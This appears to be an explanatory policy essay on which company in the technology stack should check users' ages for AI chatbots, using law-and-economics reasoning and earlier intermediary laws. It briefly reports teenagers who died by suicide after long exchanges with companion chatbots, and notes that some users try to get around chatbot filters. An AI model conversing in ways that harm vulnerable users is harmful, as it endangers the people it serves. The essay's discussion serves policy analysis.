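# Which layer of the technology stack should verify user age for AI services

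## What an age check involves and where it can sit

Age assurance is any method of establishing whether the user of a service is above or below a given age. Laws on age assurance have applied to pornography sites and social networks for some years, and legislators are now extending them to AI services, especially chatbots. When a teenager uses a chatbot on a phone, different companies may make the operating system, run the app store, train the AI model and run the app. Any of them could check the user's age, and laws so far differ on which of them should.

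The push for age checks came from the deaths of teenagers such as Sewell Setzer, 14, who died by suicide after long exchanges with companion chatbots on Character.AI, and Adam Raine, 16, who died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT. Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). Garcia, who had sued Character.AI's maker in the autumn of 2024, objected to the app's 12+ rating in the app store and asked for "proper age verification" to keep everyone under 18 away from chatbots. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the California law of that name, signed in September 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors. LaCasse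 reported a New York statute the next month in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. A Senate committee has unanimously passed a federal bill, the GUARD Act, and Fox News credited the vote to the families' testimony. By August 2026, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026).

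### Assessing, signalling and enforcing

*Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance* (Winecoff and Cooper, 2026) divides an age check into three steps. First, someone assesses the user's age from evidence. The result then has to reach whoever will act on it, often as an age signal, which is a message from one company's system to another's that gives only an age band, such as 13 to 15. Finally, someone enforces a rule by blocking the user or changing what the user gets.

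Legislatures have divided this work differently. Britain's Online Safety Act and Australia's minimum-age law for social media make the service itself responsible. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect in January 2027, assigns assessing and signalling to the operating system. According to the California Assembly's summary of the bill, whoever sets up the device account enters the user's birth date or age, and the operating system then gives apps that ask for it one of four age bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. Enforcement stays with the company behind the app. Texas's App Store Accountability Act requires the app store to sort users by age when they open an account, tie a minor's account to a parent's and obtain the parent's consent, so the store does the assessing and much of the enforcing.

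A service can also hire a verification provider, an outside firm that checks users' ages. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, expect this to be by far the most common arrangement for checks made at the moment of access. The service sends the user to the firm, which looks at an ID card or a face and sends back the answer, much as when someone logs in to one website with an account from another.

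The alternative is to check once and store the result. The device can keep the result and send it to services, which is easy for them to adopt, but they cannot verify that it is true. The device can instead hold a digital credential from a bank, a government office or a verification provider, and use it to produce a cryptographic proof of age on request. The proof shows that a trusted party did the check, but not who is holding the phone. An older friend who helps once can defeat either kind of stored result for a long time.

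Information can also travel the other way, from the service to the device. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026) describes services that label their content with an age limit, which the device uses to determine whether to show it. This suits a film or an adult website but suits a chatbot rather badly because, as *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) pointed out, a chatbot has no stock of content that anyone could classify before the conversation begins. The label has to cover the whole app, as Character.AI's 12+ rating did.

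### What counts as evidence of age

In self-declaration, the user or a parent states an age and nobody checks it. Lueks and colleagues therefore do not count it as age assurance, but California's operating-system signal relies on it.

Age verification relies on a document or an official record. The user may photograph a passport, or the user's bank may confirm the birth date it has on file.

Age estimation software guesses a person's age from their face, voice or another physical trait. It produces a range of likely ages, so it is least reliable for people close to the legal threshold.

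Age inference deduces age from behaviour or existing records, such as how someone writes to a chatbot. It needs a history of the user, so it cannot determine anyone's age on first contact, as Rescorla and colleagues note. Lueks and colleagues think that chatbot companies probably hold enough data about their users for a reasonable attempt.

These methods have very different error rates, and the terms for them are used inconsistently. Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* uses "inference" for linking a credit card and "estimation" for analysing a user's behaviour, which others would call inference. A buyer comparing two vendors' "estimation" products may therefore be comparing one that uses a camera with one that analyses chat logs.

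An age signal can completely hide how the user's age was established. Apple's system starts from a birth date that someone enters when setting up the device, with the expectation that a parent is involved, whereas Google's uses data the company already has. Both send an app much the same message, which indicates whether the user is old enough without revealing the birth date.

### Safer defaults and blocking

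Blocking means refusing minors a service or feature altogether, as a gambling site must. Safer defaults means letting minors in but giving them a modified version, and Rescorla and colleagues put general-purpose chatbots, social media, games and search in this group. Garcia was asking for blocking. Adam's Law lets the company choose. A company that identifies and excludes minors avoids most of the law's other duties, while a company that admits them must meet many requirements, including turning off the chatbot's long-term memory and push notifications by default.

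The choice between blocking minors and giving them safer defaults affects how reliable the age check has to be. A teenager who is blocked has a reason to borrow an older brother's ID. One who gets a chatbot with its memory turned off may not bother, provided that the restricted version is still worth using. Tech Policy Press was less hopeful and warned that minors who find the under-18 product inferior may move to less regulated ones. Safer defaults also make mistakes less harmful, since an adult misclassified as a child can still use the chatbot.

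It also limits who can enforce age restrictions. Winecoff and Cooper observe that operating systems and app stores can only allow or block an entire app. They cannot remove romantic role play while keeping homework help. Only someone who controls the product can do that, either by building a separate chatbot for under-18s or by tightening the filters on a single chatbot according to the user's age. Neither approach will block everything, because a chatbot composes each reply afresh and some users will try to get around the filters.

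Some protections need no age check. Matthew Raine told the senators that he did not want a 20-year-old to be talked to the way his son was, either. Under Adam's Law, a company can avoid checking ages by giving every user the minors' protections.

### The layers between the user and the model

An operating system, such as iOS, Android, Windows or Linux, runs the device and gives apps the functions they need. An app store is an app with the narrower job of helping people find, install and pay for other apps. On most devices people can install software without an app store, but iPhones and iPads are a prominent exception.

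The model provider is further from the user. It trains an AI model and supplies it to other companies, often through a programming interface, or API, which lets their software send text to the model and receive a reply. The deployer runs the service a person uses. It typically holds the user's account and decides the chatbot's persona and what it remembers.

Statutes rarely use the word "deployer". Adam's Law uses "operator", and the Digital Age Assurance Act uses "developer". According to *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a guide to the act by the law firm Kelley Drye, "developer" covers anyone who "owns, maintains, or controls" an application. The term is awkward for AI, where "developer" commonly means the company that trained the model.

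A verification provider stands outside this chain, and a company at any layer can hire one.

One company can occupy several layers. Google occupies all four, since it makes Android, runs the Play Store, trains the Gemini models and offers them to the public in its own app. OpenAI is both model provider and deployer for ChatGPT, but on a phone it depends on another company's operating system and usually another company's store. A start-up that sells a companion app running on a rented model is only a deployer. Three different firms may build a device, supply its operating system and run its store. Winecoff and Cooper criticise bills in New York and Illinois that give all three identical duties, because nobody could then say which of them had to do what.

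### One teenager, five routes to the same model

Suppose a company trains a model, offers it in its own app and on its website, sells access through an API, licenses it to a phone company for a built-in assistant, and publishes the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. A 15-year-old in California can reach the model in five ways, each involving a different set of layers.

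| Route | Operating system | App store | Deployer | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's phone app | Present | Present | Present: the model's maker | Present |
| A browser | Present, but sends websites no age signal under California's act | Absent | Present: the model's maker | Present |
| Another company's companion app | Present | Present | Present: the companion company | Present, behind the API |
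| The phone's built-in assistant | Present | Absent: the assistant came with the phone | Present: often the phone or operating-system company | Present, possibly as a supplier |
| An open-weight copy at home | Present, possibly open-source | Absent | Absent | Absent after the download |

California's scheme fits the phone app best. When the teenager downloads and opens the app, it must request the age signal. If the signal is "13 to 15", the company has what the law calls actual knowledge of the user's age range, which triggers its duties towards minors. Eichen and Leong expect age assurance for chatbot apps to consist largely of receiving this signal and attaching it to the account. If whoever set up the phone entered an adult's birth date, the app receives "18 and over" instead, and the company must treat that as the primary indicator of age unless it has clear and convincing information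 to the contrary.

If the teenager opens the same chatbot's website instead of the app, the company needs another way to check age. California's legislature considered extending the age signal to web browsing but removed that language, as the digital-rights group EFF reported. The state's proposed regulations accept facial analysis, government ID or a cryptographic proof, and explicitly reject self-declaration. A typed birth date can therefore be enough for the app but not for the website, even on the same phone.

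In the companion app the signal works again, but it goes to the companion company. The model provider receives the conversation text and knows which business is paying for it. The provider normally has no account for the teenager, so the age checks in its own app don't cover them, and California's scheme does not require anyone to send the provider the age band.

Users don't download a phone's built-in assistant, so a rule that applies at download misses it. Otherwise, this may be the easiest route to cover, because the company that asks for a birth date during phone setup may also run the assistant, in which case no age signal has to pass between firms. Adam's Law exempts "stand-alone voice assistants", a phrase that fits a smart speaker better than software inside a phone, though a phone company might argue otherwise.

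Age checks are hardest to apply when a teenager downloads a model's weights and runs them on the family computer, which requires no account. Tech Policy Press warned in 2025 that restrictions on mainstream chatbots could push children towards such models, which were improving rapidly. The operating system is the only layer left for a check, but there may be no company behind it to hold legally responsible, since decentralised groups of volunteers develop many versions of Linux. California has largely accepted this limit. GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 1856* (2026) records that the governor approved an amendment to the Digital Age Assurance Act on September 10. According to CyberInsider, the amendment excludes distributors of open-source systems from the definition of an operating system provider.

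## How to find the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply

When a 15-year-old can reach the same model by five routes, several companies could each check the teenager's age, at different costs and with different gaps in coverage. Economists and lawyers have studied this kind of choice since the 1960s, mostly for accidents. Their usual answer is to put the duty on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest total cost to society. Before the 1960s, according to *The Costs of Accidents: A Reassessment*, scholars thought the only relevant economic question about accidents was how best to compensate the victims.

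### Bargains, and what it costs to make them

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase objected to asking only how to restrain whoever causes a harm. He argued that harm is reciprocal, because protecting one side imposes a loss on the other. The aim, he wrote, is "to avoid the more serious harm" (reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes*, 2023). Age checks involve the same trade-off. Keeping a 15-year-old off a companion chatbot may protect that teenager, but the same check takes time and personal data from adults and deprives other teenagers of whatever benefit they got from the service.

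Coase's main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's crops. Two steers destroy $3 of crops a year and three destroy $6, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the cattle-raiser has to pay for the damage, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him at least $3 beyond its other costs. If he does not have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he gives up that $3 by keeping it. The third steer costs him the same $3 either way, so the law affects who pays whom but not how many cattle he keeps.

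Sometimes the victim can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose a strip of land would earn a farmer $2 a year after costs, but a neighbor's cattle destroy $3 of the crop on it. If the cattle-raiser has to compensate the farmer, both are better off if he instead pays the farmer $2.50 a year to leave the strip unplanted. The cattle-raiser pays less than the $3 he would owe for the crop, and the farmer gets more than the $2 he would earn by planting.

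All this assumes that bargaining is free, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. If that costs more than they would gain from the bargain, they won't make one, and the law's initial choice of who bears the loss stands, even when another would have been cheaper for everyone.

Bargaining over age checks is easier for some parties than for others. Millions of families cannot each negotiate with a chatbot company over what it may say to their children, but an app store and a deployer already have a contract. If the law made the deployer responsible and the store could check ages for less, the deployer could pay the store to do it. In principle, then, whether the law makes a company or the family responsible matters more than which of the two companies it picks. In practice, a small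 deployer has little room to negotiate with a large store.

Coase wrote that "all solutions have costs", and he counted doing nothing among a government's options when bargaining fails. He thought regulation was most likely to help when a harm affects many people, as smoke does, but warned that a general rule will also apply in cases where it clearly makes no sense. For example, a law written for romantic companion chatbots may well also cover a homework helper.

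### Who can weigh the costs and act on them

Coase called for patient study of how markets, firms and governments handle harm in practice, but did not say how a court should choose between the parties. Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, proposed a test in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. He imagined a law that made an arbitrary person bear all the costs of an accident. The party this person would gain most from bribing to behave differently is the cheapest cost avoider, also called the least-cost avoider.

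Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of a Yale Law Journal article, turned this into a rule for courts. They contrasted it with the test of the American judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the cost of the accident multiplied by its probability. Hand's test requires the court to compare these amounts, which Hand warned were almost impossible to estimate. Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's rule, the court decides only which party was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. That party then bears the loss and chooses its own precautions.

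This approach is attractive for chatbots because legislators know little about how often a given check fails, and what they know soon goes out of date, whereas a company that pays for the failures has a reason to find out how often they happen.

Giving the duty to the wrong party can waste money even if that party prevents the harm. In one of Calabresi and Hirschoff's examples, an injurer can prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim can prevent it for $50. If victims lose their claim whenever they neglect a worthwhile precaution, the injurer may do nothing and let the victim spend the $50, which is $45 more than necessary. Calabresi and Hirschoff also divide the cost of a precaution among all the accidents it prevents, so a $100 device that stops ten equal accidents costs $10 for each. By that reasoning, it would be unfair to charge the whole cost of an app store's age check to chatbots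 if the same check also protects children from gambling apps.

Also in 1972, the economist Harold Demsetz suggested that court decisions might generally be understood as placing liability on the party "who can, at least cost, reduce the probability of a costly interaction happening". The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) quotes this line in a court brief against Texas's app store law. Demsetz's wording requires only that the party can make harm less likely, which is useful here because no age check will prevent every case.

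### Making a bystander responsible

The deployer runs the chatbot, so making it answer for what the chatbot does to a child needs no special theory. The app store, the operating system company and often the model provider are further from the harm. A duty on them is closer to what Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, called gatekeeper liability, which falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. He had in mind people such as the accountants and lawyers of fraudulent companies. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes his four conditions for imposing it, which come to this:

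- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the wrongdoers themselves.
- The gatekeepers do not already have enough reason of their own to intervene.
- The gatekeepers can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
- Legal rules can get the gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

App stores can verify age at fairly low cost. Sperry (2024), in *The Law & Economics of Online Age Verification and Parental Consent*, opposes requiring them to do so but grants that they often already have data on users' ages. Verification by app stores is less reliable, however, because users can bypass it by using a browser, as ICLE points out.

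Kraakman also distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, from chaperones, who have a continuing relationship with a client and can watch and influence what the client does. An app store is a bouncer because it can only admit or refuse a whole app. A deployer is in a chaperone's position because it can see the conversation and control the filters.

*Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) makes the best-known economic case for holding online intermediaries liable. It applies the economics of indirect liability to computer viruses, starting with the example of a shop that employs a delivery driver. If the driver is easy to identify and can pay for any accident, and if he and the shop can negotiate freely, the law need not make the shop liable, because their contract will assign each precaution to whoever can take it most cheaply. If the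 driver has no money, however, the shop can leave liability with him, and victims can recover only what he is able to pay.

Indirect liability is worth considering when the law cannot reach the direct wrongdoer or the parties cannot contract. Lichtman and Posner then consider whether the intermediary can detect or deter the harm, and whether liability would usefully make it do less of a risky activity. Meeting these conditions is not always enough to justify liability. For example, a telephone company could catch more crank callers by studying everyone's calls, but Lichtman and Posner think it should not have to, because that would invade customers' privacy and interfere with too many ordinary calls.

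This reasoning gives different answers for different chatbots. OpenAI and Google are easy to find and sue, so there is little need to make an app store responsible for ChatGPT or Gemini. But if a companion app comes from an anonymous developer with no assets, the store or the model provider may be the only party a court can reach. This would support a store duty limited to apps from such developers, but the Texas law covers almost every app.

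Lichtman and Posner were also suspicious of companies that deliberately make themselves unable to prevent harm. Their example was a taxi business that puts each cab in a separate company. A deployer that avoids learning its users' ages, or a model provider whose API has no field for an age band, might deserve the same suspicion. But holding less personal data is also good privacy practice, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which motive a company has.

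### Collateral censorship

The standard objection to gatekeeper liability is that gatekeepers will overreact. Hamdani, in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (2002), argued that internet service providers have different incentives from their users, so full liability would lead to excessive censorship. An app store makes little or nothing from one more download of an obscure chatbot but could pay heavily if a child comes to harm through it. It is therefore safer for the store to remove the app, even if most of the app's users are adults who like it. When an intermediary blocks lawful speech to protect itself from liability, the loss is called collateral censorship.

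Lichtman and Posner thought the risk of driving marginal customers off the internet was not a good enough reason to reject liability. Restaurants bring customers to neighbouring shops without being paid for it, yet nobody proposes relaxing the health code to keep more restaurants open. If liability does drive customers away, they argued, the government should subsidise those customers and keep the liability. This argument works better for viruses than for age checks, because nobody has a lawful interest in receiving a virus, whereas much of what a store or deployer would block for fear of liability is lawful. A subsidy can make up for a higher price, but it does little for an adult who will not send a passport photo to a company in order to talk about depression.

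ICLE uses the term more broadly, to include minors who cannot download a newspaper app without a parent's approval and adults who refuse to prove their age. Those losses may be just as large, but the statute causes them even if the store is not overcautious. Any account of the losses from an age check should still include them.

### Adding up the cost of each placement

These ideas can be put into one sum for each layer that might receive the duty:

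Total cost = checking cost + harm that still gets through + adults wrongly refused or deterred + expected breach loss

Checking cost includes users' time and companies' spending. The harm that still gets through depends on how often the check fails and how much use never goes through it. The third term covers adults whom the check mistakes for children and adults who leave when asked for ID. Kraakman likewise counted the costs of gatekeeping to innocent third parties. Expected breach loss is the probability that the collected data leaks, multiplied by the damage the leak would do. A 1% yearly chance of a leak that does 500 units of damage adds 5 units a year.

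The sum leaves out any benefit that minors get from the service. A legislature that believes they benefit should subtract that benefit from the harm before doing the sum, or blocking will look better than it is.

An example with invented numbers shows how the sum works. Suppose that with no checks chatbots do 100 units of harm to minors, and leave out deterred adults and breaches for now. An app store check costs 5 and stops 90% of the harm, but only on the share of use, *s*, that passes through installed apps. It leaves 100 − 90*s* of harm, for a total of 105 − 90*s*. If deployers check instead, they spend 25, because each has to build or buy its own system, and they stop 70% of the harm on every route they run. That leaves 30 of harm, for a total of 55.

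The store check has the lower total cost when 105 − 90*s* is less than 55, which happens when *s* exceeds about 56%. Below that, the other check is the better choice because more minors encounter it, even though it costs five times as much and catches a smaller proportion of those who do. If *s* falls below about 6%, the store check is worse than doing nothing.

Including the omitted costs changes the threshold. If asking every phone owner for ID deters adults at a cost of 10, while deployers deter nobody, the store needs *s* to exceed about 67%. Teenagers can also change *s* by switching to the website. If a fifth of those the store turns away do so, its check stops 72% of the harm on its share instead of 90%, and the threshold rises to about 69% even without counting the deterred adults. Kraakman's condition about wrongdoers' alternatives is so hard to meet because some users will avoid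 a gate once it is guarded, so the share of use that passes through it beforehand overstates the share it will control.

There are no agreed figures to replace the invented ones, and people who use the same method reach opposite conclusions. *A Coasean Analysis of Online Age-Verification and Parental-Consent Regimes* (Sperry, 2023) finds that parents and teenagers together are the cheapest avoiders. Sperry (2024) adds that one parental approval takes little effort, but approving every download, including harmless ones, could add up to a considerable burden for families. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that courts and legislators have relied on outdated economics to shield platforms from liability. After accounting for automated monitoring and the money platforms can make by tolerating bad actors, Spier and Van Loo find no economic justification for a broad shield. Sperry works at ICLE, which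 discloses that its funders include firms with stakes on both sides of the questions it studies.

### When no single company is the cheapest

The search for a single least-cost avoider assumes that one party's precaution can replace another's. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) shows that this is a special case. In the standard model of accidents, two parties spend *x* and *y* on care, the expected loss *l*(*x*, *y*) falls as they spend more, and the best outcome minimises *l*(*x*, *y*) + *x* + *y*. Care is "alternative" if more spending by one party makes the other's spending less productive, and "joint" if it makes the other's more productive. Looking for a single least-cost avoider makes sense only at the extreme of alternative care, where care by one party means that the other should spend nothing. Two barges on a collision course are an example, because only one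 of them needs to change direction.

Age assurance often requires more than one party to act. An age signal prevents nothing if the deployer ignores it, and a deployer's under-18 filter does little if nobody knows which users are under 18. Two complete age checks on the same user are closer to alternatives, since the second mostly repeats the first.

Different layers can also check users who arrive by different routes. In the invented example, suppose the store checks everyone who arrives through an installed app and deployers check only the rest, so their cost falls in proportion. The total cost is then 60 − 45*s*.

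| Share of use through installed apps | Store alone | Deployers alone | Each covers its own route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 78 | 55 | 46.5 |
| 60% | 51 | 55 | 33 |
| 90% | 24 | 55 | 19.5 |

Dividing the work is the cheapest choice in every row, but this assumes that deployers' costs fall when they check fewer people. If they have to spend the full 25 to build a system however few people use it, the total becomes 60 − 20*s*, and dividing the work is cheapest only when *s* is between 25% and about 64%. A large deployer can probably spread this fixed cost over its website users, but a start-up with only a few hundred may not be able to.

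Dividing a duty is different from leaving it unclear who holds it. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call the danger of leaving it unclear a "tragedy of common safety". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that either of two companies could spend 10 to prevent an expected harm of 16, and each thinks there is an even chance that a court will later pick it as the one that should have acted. A company that acts spends 10 but saves only 8 in expected damages, while the other company saves the remaining 8. Neither acts, although society would gain 6 if one did.

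Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa propose fining parties that break a stated rule of conduct, whether or not anyone gets hurt. This supports Winecoff and Cooper's complaint about bills that give device makers, operating systems and app stores identical duties. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's model fits drivers better than technology companies, though, because it assumes that the parties cannot agree beforehand on who will act, and an app store and a deployer can. The model also assumes an ideal regulator, leaving out the risk of industry capture.

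The company that can find out a user's age most cheaply may also differ from the company that can act on it most cheaply. Calabresi and Hirschoff recognized that the party best placed to weigh the costs is not always best placed to act, and that a court then has to compare the parties' advantages. For a chatbot on a child's phone, the operating system company may learn the birth date at almost no cost while a parent sets up the device, but it cannot change the chatbot's replies. The deployer can change them, but it may have to ask for ID to learn the user's age. If the operating system company assesses age and the deployer enforces the rules, each does what it is better placed to do, but the age signal has to reach the deployer intact and the deployer has to be able to trust it.

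A company that runs both the operating system and the AI service, as Google does, avoids much of that bargaining. Coase explained firms as a way to replace bargains between separate parties with a manager's decision. But a start-up whose companion app runs on Android needs Google to send it the user's age band, either by choice or because a law requires it.

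## What earlier laws asked of online intermediaries

Since 1996, Congress has repeatedly decided which online intermediary, if any, must act against a harm it did not cause. Whether Google should have to send a user's age band to a start-up's app is a new version of that question, and there is now some evidence of how companies respond to such laws.

### Hosts and what their users post

In the early 1990s, an online service could increase its risk of liability for users' posts by moderating them. A federal court held in 1991 that CompuServe, which did not review the newsletters it carried, was not liable for an allegedly defamatory one. In 1995, a New York court treated Prodigy as the publisher of a user's post, largely because Prodigy screened its message boards. The rulings therefore gave services a reason not to screen content, even if they wanted to keep pornography away from children.

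Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It also protects a service that removes material in good faith. Providers must tell new customers that parental-control tools are commercially available, but they need not find out whether a child is using the account.

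Hosts could see what their users posted, though large ones could not read it all, and the law let them choose whether to act on it. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that AOL was not liable even for posts that the victim had reported. A similar immunity for age checks would let a chatbot company experiment with them without being liable for every child it missed, but it would also let the company skip the checks entirely.

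In 1998 Congress passed the Child Online Protection Act to keep online pornography from minors. It set fines and prison terms for operators of commercial websites who gave minors access to material harmful to them. Operators had a defence if they asked for a credit card or accepted a digital certificate of age. The act exempted internet access providers, search tools and hosts, so the whole duty fell on the publisher. Courts blocked it on First Amendment grounds before anyone could enforce it.

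### Acting on a complaint

Section 230 does not cover copyright. Congress addressed that in section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, also in 1998. A company that hosts users' uploads does not have to pay damages for their infringements if it does not know about them, does not profit directly from infringement it can control, and promptly removes material when the copyright owner sends a valid notice. The host does not have to search for infringements. That job falls to the owner, who knows which works it has licensed.

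A host has little reason to question a notice, because it risks liability if it ignores a valid one and almost nothing if it obeys an invalid one. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) lists experiments that tested this. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a 19th-century political essay, long out of copyright, through ten internet providers and sent each a false complaint. Seven took the essay down. Oxford researchers did much the same with a passage from John Stuart Mill. The British provider removed it without question, but the American one first asked for the formal statements that section 512 requires, some under penalty of perjury. These experiments were tiny, but they suggest that making complaints slightly harder to file can protect lawful speech.

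*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from more than 108 million takedown requests, most of them aimed at Google's web search. Nearly 30% were of questionable validity, and about one in 25 targeted material that did not match the work the sender claimed to own. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* fairly objects that notices to Google cannot represent all notices. The 30% is also a share of requests, so it does not show how many lawful pages were removed.

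A user whose upload is taken down can send a counter-notice, and the host must then restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner goes to court. The companies that Urban and colleagues interviewed described this procedure as impractical and little used. In Jon Penney's survey of 1,296 people, only 34% said they would contest a takedown they believed was mistaken. Adults whom a chatbot company misclassifies as teenagers are in a similar position. If they can appeal only by sending a passport photo, many will probably put up with the teenage version or leave.

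An internet access provider sees much less than a host. *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) concerned the provider Cox, to which record companies had sent 163,148 notices in about two years, each identifying an internet address that someone had used for piracy. Cox could match the address to a subscriber's account but could not tell which person in the household or coffee shop was responsible. It sent warnings and suspended accounts, but it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a provider that knows about infringement and fails to stop it is not liable unless it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

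A shared family tablet gives the operating system company the same difficulty, since several people use one account. *Cox* does not prevent a legislature from giving that company an explicit duty, but it shows a weakness in safe harbours. Section 512 protects access providers that adopt a policy of terminating repeat infringers. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed only with the result, objected that the ruling makes this protection obsolete, because a provider that faces no liability doesn't need it. By the same logic, a safe harbour for companies that check ages will influence only those that would otherwise be liable.

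### COPPA and the advantage of not asking

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which also dates from 1998, puts its duties on the service itself. Before collecting personal information from a child under 13, a service must notify the parents and obtain their verifiable consent. This applies to services directed at children and to general-audience services with actual knowledge that a user is under 13.

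A website for toddlers always has these duties, but a general-audience service can avoid them by never learning that a user is a child. According to the Reason Foundation's *Congress doesn't need to abandon the "actual knowledge" standard*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, has long told general-audience services that they need not investigate users' ages. In 2011 the FTC explained that Congress had deliberately chosen not to hold companies liable for what they should have worked out from browsing patterns or lists of friends. Congress feared that such liability would lead companies to guess users' ages or block far more people than Congress intended.

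If a service does ask users their age, it can rely on self-declaration, as Arroyo (2026) notes in *To Read This, Please Upload Photo ID*. A general-audience service can also turn away anyone who admits to being under 13, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Now, On the Internet, Will Everyone Know if You're a Child?*. Many services used a birth-date box and a minimum age of 13. A child who entered an earlier birth year could get in, and the company would record the child as at least 13.

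Two years after Section 230 removed the legal penalty for reviewing users' posts, COPPA gave companies a legal reason to avoid learning users' ages. Lichtman and Posner's suspicion of companies that make themselves unable to prevent harm seems to fit those that avoided learning ages, although they were responding to incentives Congress had created.

Services that could not plead ignorance often failed to comply too. Egelman's *Informing Future Privacy Enforcement* cites a study that found most child-directed mobile apps appeared to violate COPPA. Only the FTC and state attorneys general can enforce the law, and they bring few cases, although some are large. Google and YouTube paid $170 million in 2019, and the games company Epic paid $275 million in 2022.

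Almost three decades after COPPA was passed, it can still take a trial to determine whether the law applies to a large social network. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Meta had not given parents the notices COPPA requires, but left a jury to decide whether Meta had to follow COPPA at all, the Daily Journal reported. A jury may never decide that, because Meta and a coalition of 51 attorneys general reached a proposed settlement, which the California Attorney General announced in August in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

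Companies that run chatbots are less able to remain unaware that a user is a child, because a ten-year-old who wants help with fractions may well mention being in fifth grade. In 2024 the advocacy groups Center for Digital Democracy and Fairplay asked the FTC to confirm that a company has actual knowledge when a user tells its chatbot that they are under 13. If that does not count, a company can store a child's statement of their age on its servers and still lack actual knowledge under the law.

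Companies also worried that the check might break the law, since scanning a child's face means collecting personal information without a parent's consent. In its February 2026 *COPPA* policy statement, the FTC promised not to bring cases over data that general- and mixed-audience services collect only to determine age, provided that they delete it promptly and use a reasonably accurate method. Companies still have a reason not to check, because a check that identifies an 11-year-old gives them actual knowledge and all the duties that follow.

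Two Senate bills would replace the actual knowledge standard with a test of whether a user's age is "fairly implied". The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, warns that companies unsure of what this means would collect more data from everyone. That is plausible, but the present rule also harms children. COPPA does not protect teenagers either, so it would not have covered Sewell Setzer or Adam Raine.

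### Payment firms and online gambling

Many gambling websites operated from countries where American prosecutors could not easily reach them, so in 2006 Congress turned to the companies that handled their payments. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act barred gambling businesses from accepting payments for illegal online bets, and federal rules under it require banks and card networks to have procedures for identifying and blocking such payments.

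A card network could see a code for the type of merchant and whether the sale took place online, but not the bet itself. A bank that processed a cheque saw little more than a name and an amount, so the rules rely mainly on banks to vet businesses when they open accounts.

PartyGaming, a large poker company listed in London, left the American market almost at once. Other sites stayed, and in 2011 prosecutors alleged that three of the biggest had disguised players' deposits as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls. The rules also affected lawful gambling. The act protects a bank that blocks a legal payment it reasonably believes is illegal, and when New Jersey licensed online casinos in 2013, many banks refused card payments to them.

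A payment rule for companion chatbots would have some of the same strengths, since even an anonymous foreign developer wants to get paid. But it would not reach free chatbots. It would also be a weak check on users' age, because the bank knows the cardholder's age, and the cardholder may be a parent paying for a child's subscription.

### Two checks on mail-order tobacco

The Prevent All Cigarette Trafficking Act, a 2010 federal law, requires shops that sell cigarettes remotely to arrange two age checks. Before accepting an order, the seller must collect the buyer's name, birth date and address and compare them with a commercial database. It must then use a delivery service that requires an adult to sign for the package and show photo ID.

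Each check covers a weakness in the other. The database can confirm that an adult with those details exists, but a 15-year-old may have entered his father's. The driver can see who is at the door, but any adult in the house may sign, so even the two checks together are imperfect.

States cannot always choose which company checks age. Maine tried to make carriers responsible for deliveries of tobacco to minors, but in 2008 the Supreme Court held that a federal law on freight transport overrode the state's rules. The 2010 act regulates delivery through the seller, who must choose a suitable delivery method. It also generally forbids carriers to deliver for sellers on a federal list of violators.

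Required age checks at sale and delivery can both fail. In *Electronic Cigarette Sales to Minors via the Internet*, Williams, Derrick and Ribisl (2015) had teenagers aged 14 to 17 place 98 online orders for e-cigarettes in North Carolina. The state required online sellers to verify age, although the federal act did not yet cover e-cigarettes. Sellers rejected only five orders because of age, and the teenagers received about three-quarters of what they ordered. No carrier tried to check age, and drivers left 95% of the packages at the door.

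For chatbots, an age signal from the phone resembles the database check, and a face scan when the app opens resembles the driver's check. If each company relies on the other to verify age, a teenager may get past both checks as easily as these teenagers did.

### A chatbot's own words

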